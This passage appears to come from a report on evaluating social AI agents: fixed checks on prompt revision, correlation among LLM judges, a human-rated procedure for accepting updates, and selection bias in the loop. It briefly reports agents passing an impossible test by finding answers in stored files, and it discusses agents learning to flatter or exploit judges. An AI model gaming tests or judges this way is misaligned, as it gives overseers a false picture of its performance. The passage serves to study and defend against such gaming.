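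### Fixed checks in a production system

Some failures can be detected without judgement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Vansh Wahi, September 2026) describes months of automatic prompt revision across ten evaluation suites, nine for legal and commercial documents and one for code quality. A language model reviewed each proposed revision but couldn't overrule a rejection by a fixed check.

Wahi first tried to improve the code-quality judge itself. The table shows how often the judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores for 54 sets of code, and its average error on a five-point scale.

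| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for one kind of memory leak | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for another kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score instead of after it | 51.9% | 0.57 |

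Changing the order of the output helped, but rewriting the rubric made almost no difference. Even the best version produced only three more matches than the original rubric, and Wahi ran each version once. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 sets. A model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39, so the table mostly measures agreement with that model.

In about 50 rounds of prompt revision, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals by fixed checks:

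- Six revisions lowered the pass rate when the system ran the tests again, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.
- Three told the agent to read files or run commands.
- Two added too many examples.
- One replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder.
- One passed a test case that no honest agent could pass.

The total overstates what the checks achieved. The two revisions with too many examples broke a limit, but the revising model's instructions had set a higher one. The placeholder revision had won because the software replaced unreadable output with a middling score that happened to be closer to people's scores. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the error. The six reversals were the most useful, since the reviewing model had approved all six revisions, but some suites relied on a model judge to decide what counted as a pass.

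The test case was unintentionally impossible because it required the agent to flag a full stop in a contract as a serious violation. Agents that passed it had found the answers in stored files, and their reported score of 100 per cent fell to 68.1 per cent once they lost access. SOTOPIA's antique chair negotiation could provide a similar check on judges. No price meets both parties' targets, so a judge that gives both full marks for the price has made a mistake.

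Fixed checks could not correct judges that rated a punctuation error as more serious than an illegal contract term, or that rejected sound reasoning because it used different words. These errors matter most in social evaluation, because a program can check whether a seller revealed a secret number but not whether the seller was kind.

### Panels of judges

When no fixed rule applies, a developer might ask several models and take a majority vote. Suppose three judges are each wrong 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two or all three are wrong:

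3 · 0.3² · 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 21.6 per cent.

If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 30 per cent of the time, and two of the judges add nothing.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real judges fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

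effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

The total can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6, however many judges are added. In the three-judge example, if the judges share a single verdict in 39 per cent of cases and err independently in the rest, the majority is wrong about 25 per cent of the time.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0 per cent of items and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. On another collection, the best judge was right on 84.2 per cent and the panel on 77.7 per cent, but a developer without the correct labels couldn't have known which judge to pick. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable answers that lost a close human vote. But where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 votes.

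Choosing judges from different model families helped less than expected. The correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and each of the three most similar pairs came from two different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, reports a larger difference, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single judge. The configurations varied the prompt as well as the model, which may explain the high correlation within families.

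Neither study tested social behaviour, where the judges' shared preferences could make the problem worse. The closest evidence comes from Sotopia-RL, where five model judges all found a gain that barely appeared in human ratings, although the human sample was small. A panel helps reduce the influence of any one model's quirks and find disputed episodes to send to human raters.

### A procedure for a social agent

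The following procedure combines these checks:

1. Before training, write a pool of scenarios and choose partners from several model families. Freeze both, and hide them from training.
2. In each round, draw 125 unused tasks at random. Have the current agent and the new one play the same character with the same partner.
3. Give a rater both transcripts in random order, without naming the agents. The rater scores both on every dimension and then picks the better one.
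4. Have the in-loop judge score the same transcripts, and subtract the gain that people report from the gain that the judge reports.
5. Have the judge score again 200 older episodes that already have human scores.
6. Adopt the new agent only if people find a clear gain and no dimension has fallen too far below the starting agent's level. Stop training on the judge if it clearly overstates the gain.

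Under the earlier assumptions about how scores vary, 125 paired tasks are enough to detect a half-point gain. Having a second rater score 25 of the tasks lets the developer measure agreement. Each round then needs 300 episode ratings, which would take 50 to 75 hours and cost $620 to $930 at SOTOPIA's pace and pay. Rating the 200 older episodes, with one rater each, adds a one-time cost of about $410 to $620. These estimates exclude recruitment and training, which are included in the $7.50 per vote that Wang and colleagues spent.

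Suppose the judge's scores rise by 1.1 points in one round and human scores rise by 0.5. The 95 per cent margin on the human figure is about ±0.35, so the new agent is probably better and the developer can adopt it. But the judge overstates the gain by 0.6. If its error on each episode has a standard deviation of 1.5 and is independent for the two agents, the margin on that 0.6 is about ±0.37. The judge has therefore diverged from human raters, and the developer should repair or replace it before training further. The developer can also use the human labels to correct the judge's average over a larger set of episodes.

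Repeated testing raises the risk of a false alarm. A developer who plans ten rounds can divide the error rate by ten, which widens the two margins to about ±0.50 and ±0.53, or use a sequential test like SEALEDLOOP's. The developer should also compare each gap with the starting agent's to catch slow drift. A gap that grows by 0.2 points a round may never stand out in any one round, but after five rounds it has grown by a full point.

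Re-scoring the older episodes in step 5 shows whether the judge has changed, for example because its provider updated the model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this on assistant replies and summaries. With 200 human-labelled items, re-scoring one after every five new items detected a real change of model in all 60 runs on replies and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 items and less frequent checks, it detected the change in only 7 per cent of runs. An ordinary significance test repeated after every observation raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the reply runs where nothing had changed. Judge calls cost about $0.0016 each, so re-scoring 200 items cost about 30 cents. Social transcripts are longer, but re-scoring them should still cost only a few dollars.

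These fixed items can't show that an agent has learned to exploit an unchanged judge, so the procedure also needs human ratings of new episodes.

None of these studies tested the whole procedure on social agents. The evidence for its parts is uneven:

| Part | Tested on social behaviour | Tested on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Blind human ratings of old and new agents | Yes, after training (SOTOPIA-π) | Driving (Huang and colleagues) |
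| Several fixed partners | Yes (SocialRL) | – |
| Comparing judge and human gains | Yes, after training (SOTOPIA-π) | Essays |
| Hidden tasks that decide each update | No | Driving and robot arms (Huang and colleagues) |
| A minimum score for every dimension | No | Arithmetic and geometry (Hamm and Zhang) |
| Re-scoring old episodes | No | Replies and summaries (Li) |

### When the check becomes part of the loop

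Any check that a developer uses often enough to choose between versions becomes part of the loop, even if its scores never enter the reward. Suppose a developer tests 20 new agents that are all as good as the current one. With 125 tasks each, the measured gains have a standard error of about 0.18, so the highest-scoring of the 20 will appear to have improved by about a third of a point. If some of the agents flatter the raters, the developer will also tend to choose those.

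Hamm and Zhang observed this kind of overstatement in their prompt experiments. With ten test items per category, the final prompt's measured gain was 6.8 percentage points too large when the model revising the prompt could see those items. Hiding them reduced the error only to 4.6 points, because the loop still selected prompts by their scores on the same items. Using 40 items per category helped more, reducing the error to about one point whether or not the model could see them.

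Another option is to give the training process only a pass or fail result for each update. Wahi's system instead returned detailed objections for up to three attempts. He acknowledges that a revision accepted on the third attempt may simply suit the reviewer better. Withholding details need not slow progress much. In Park and Choi's experiment, agents given only the verdict averaged 110 sign-ups, and those also given the numbers averaged 113, though each condition had only three runs.

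If training learns nothing but the verdicts, a developer can reuse one hidden set and still limit the error. Hamm and Zhang prove that, with probability 1 − δ, every estimated score on a scale from 0 to 1 is within

√((*k* · ln(*T* + 1) + ln(2*KmT*/δ)) / 2*n*)

of its true value. Here *T* is the number of rounds, *k* the maximum number of accepted updates, *K* the number of categories, *m* the number of agents compared each round and *n* the number of items per category. For 20 rounds, five accepted updates, SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, two agents and δ = 0.05, an error of at most 0.1 requires about 1,230 tasks. With new tasks each round, the corresponding figure is about 470 per round.

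These are worst-case numbers, but they suggest that reusing scenarios is not worthwhile when people do the scoring. Each new agent produces new transcripts, so people would have to rate 1,230 per agent instead of 470. Writing new scenarios takes less work, and SOTOPIA's 450 tasks are enough for three rounds of 125.

New tasks don't remove a preference that all the raters share. If people consistently reward flattery, every round will favour agents that flatter, even if the developer hides the tasks well. Recording an outside score doesn't help either if the in-loop judge still decides which policies to keep. Huang and colleagues found that their loops kept policies that the sealed judge had scored as worse. A developer can use one outside check to choose a version in each round and save another for the end. For a negotiating agent, the final check could be the number of human partners who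 agree to deal with it again, provided the developer hasn't already used that number to choose a version.
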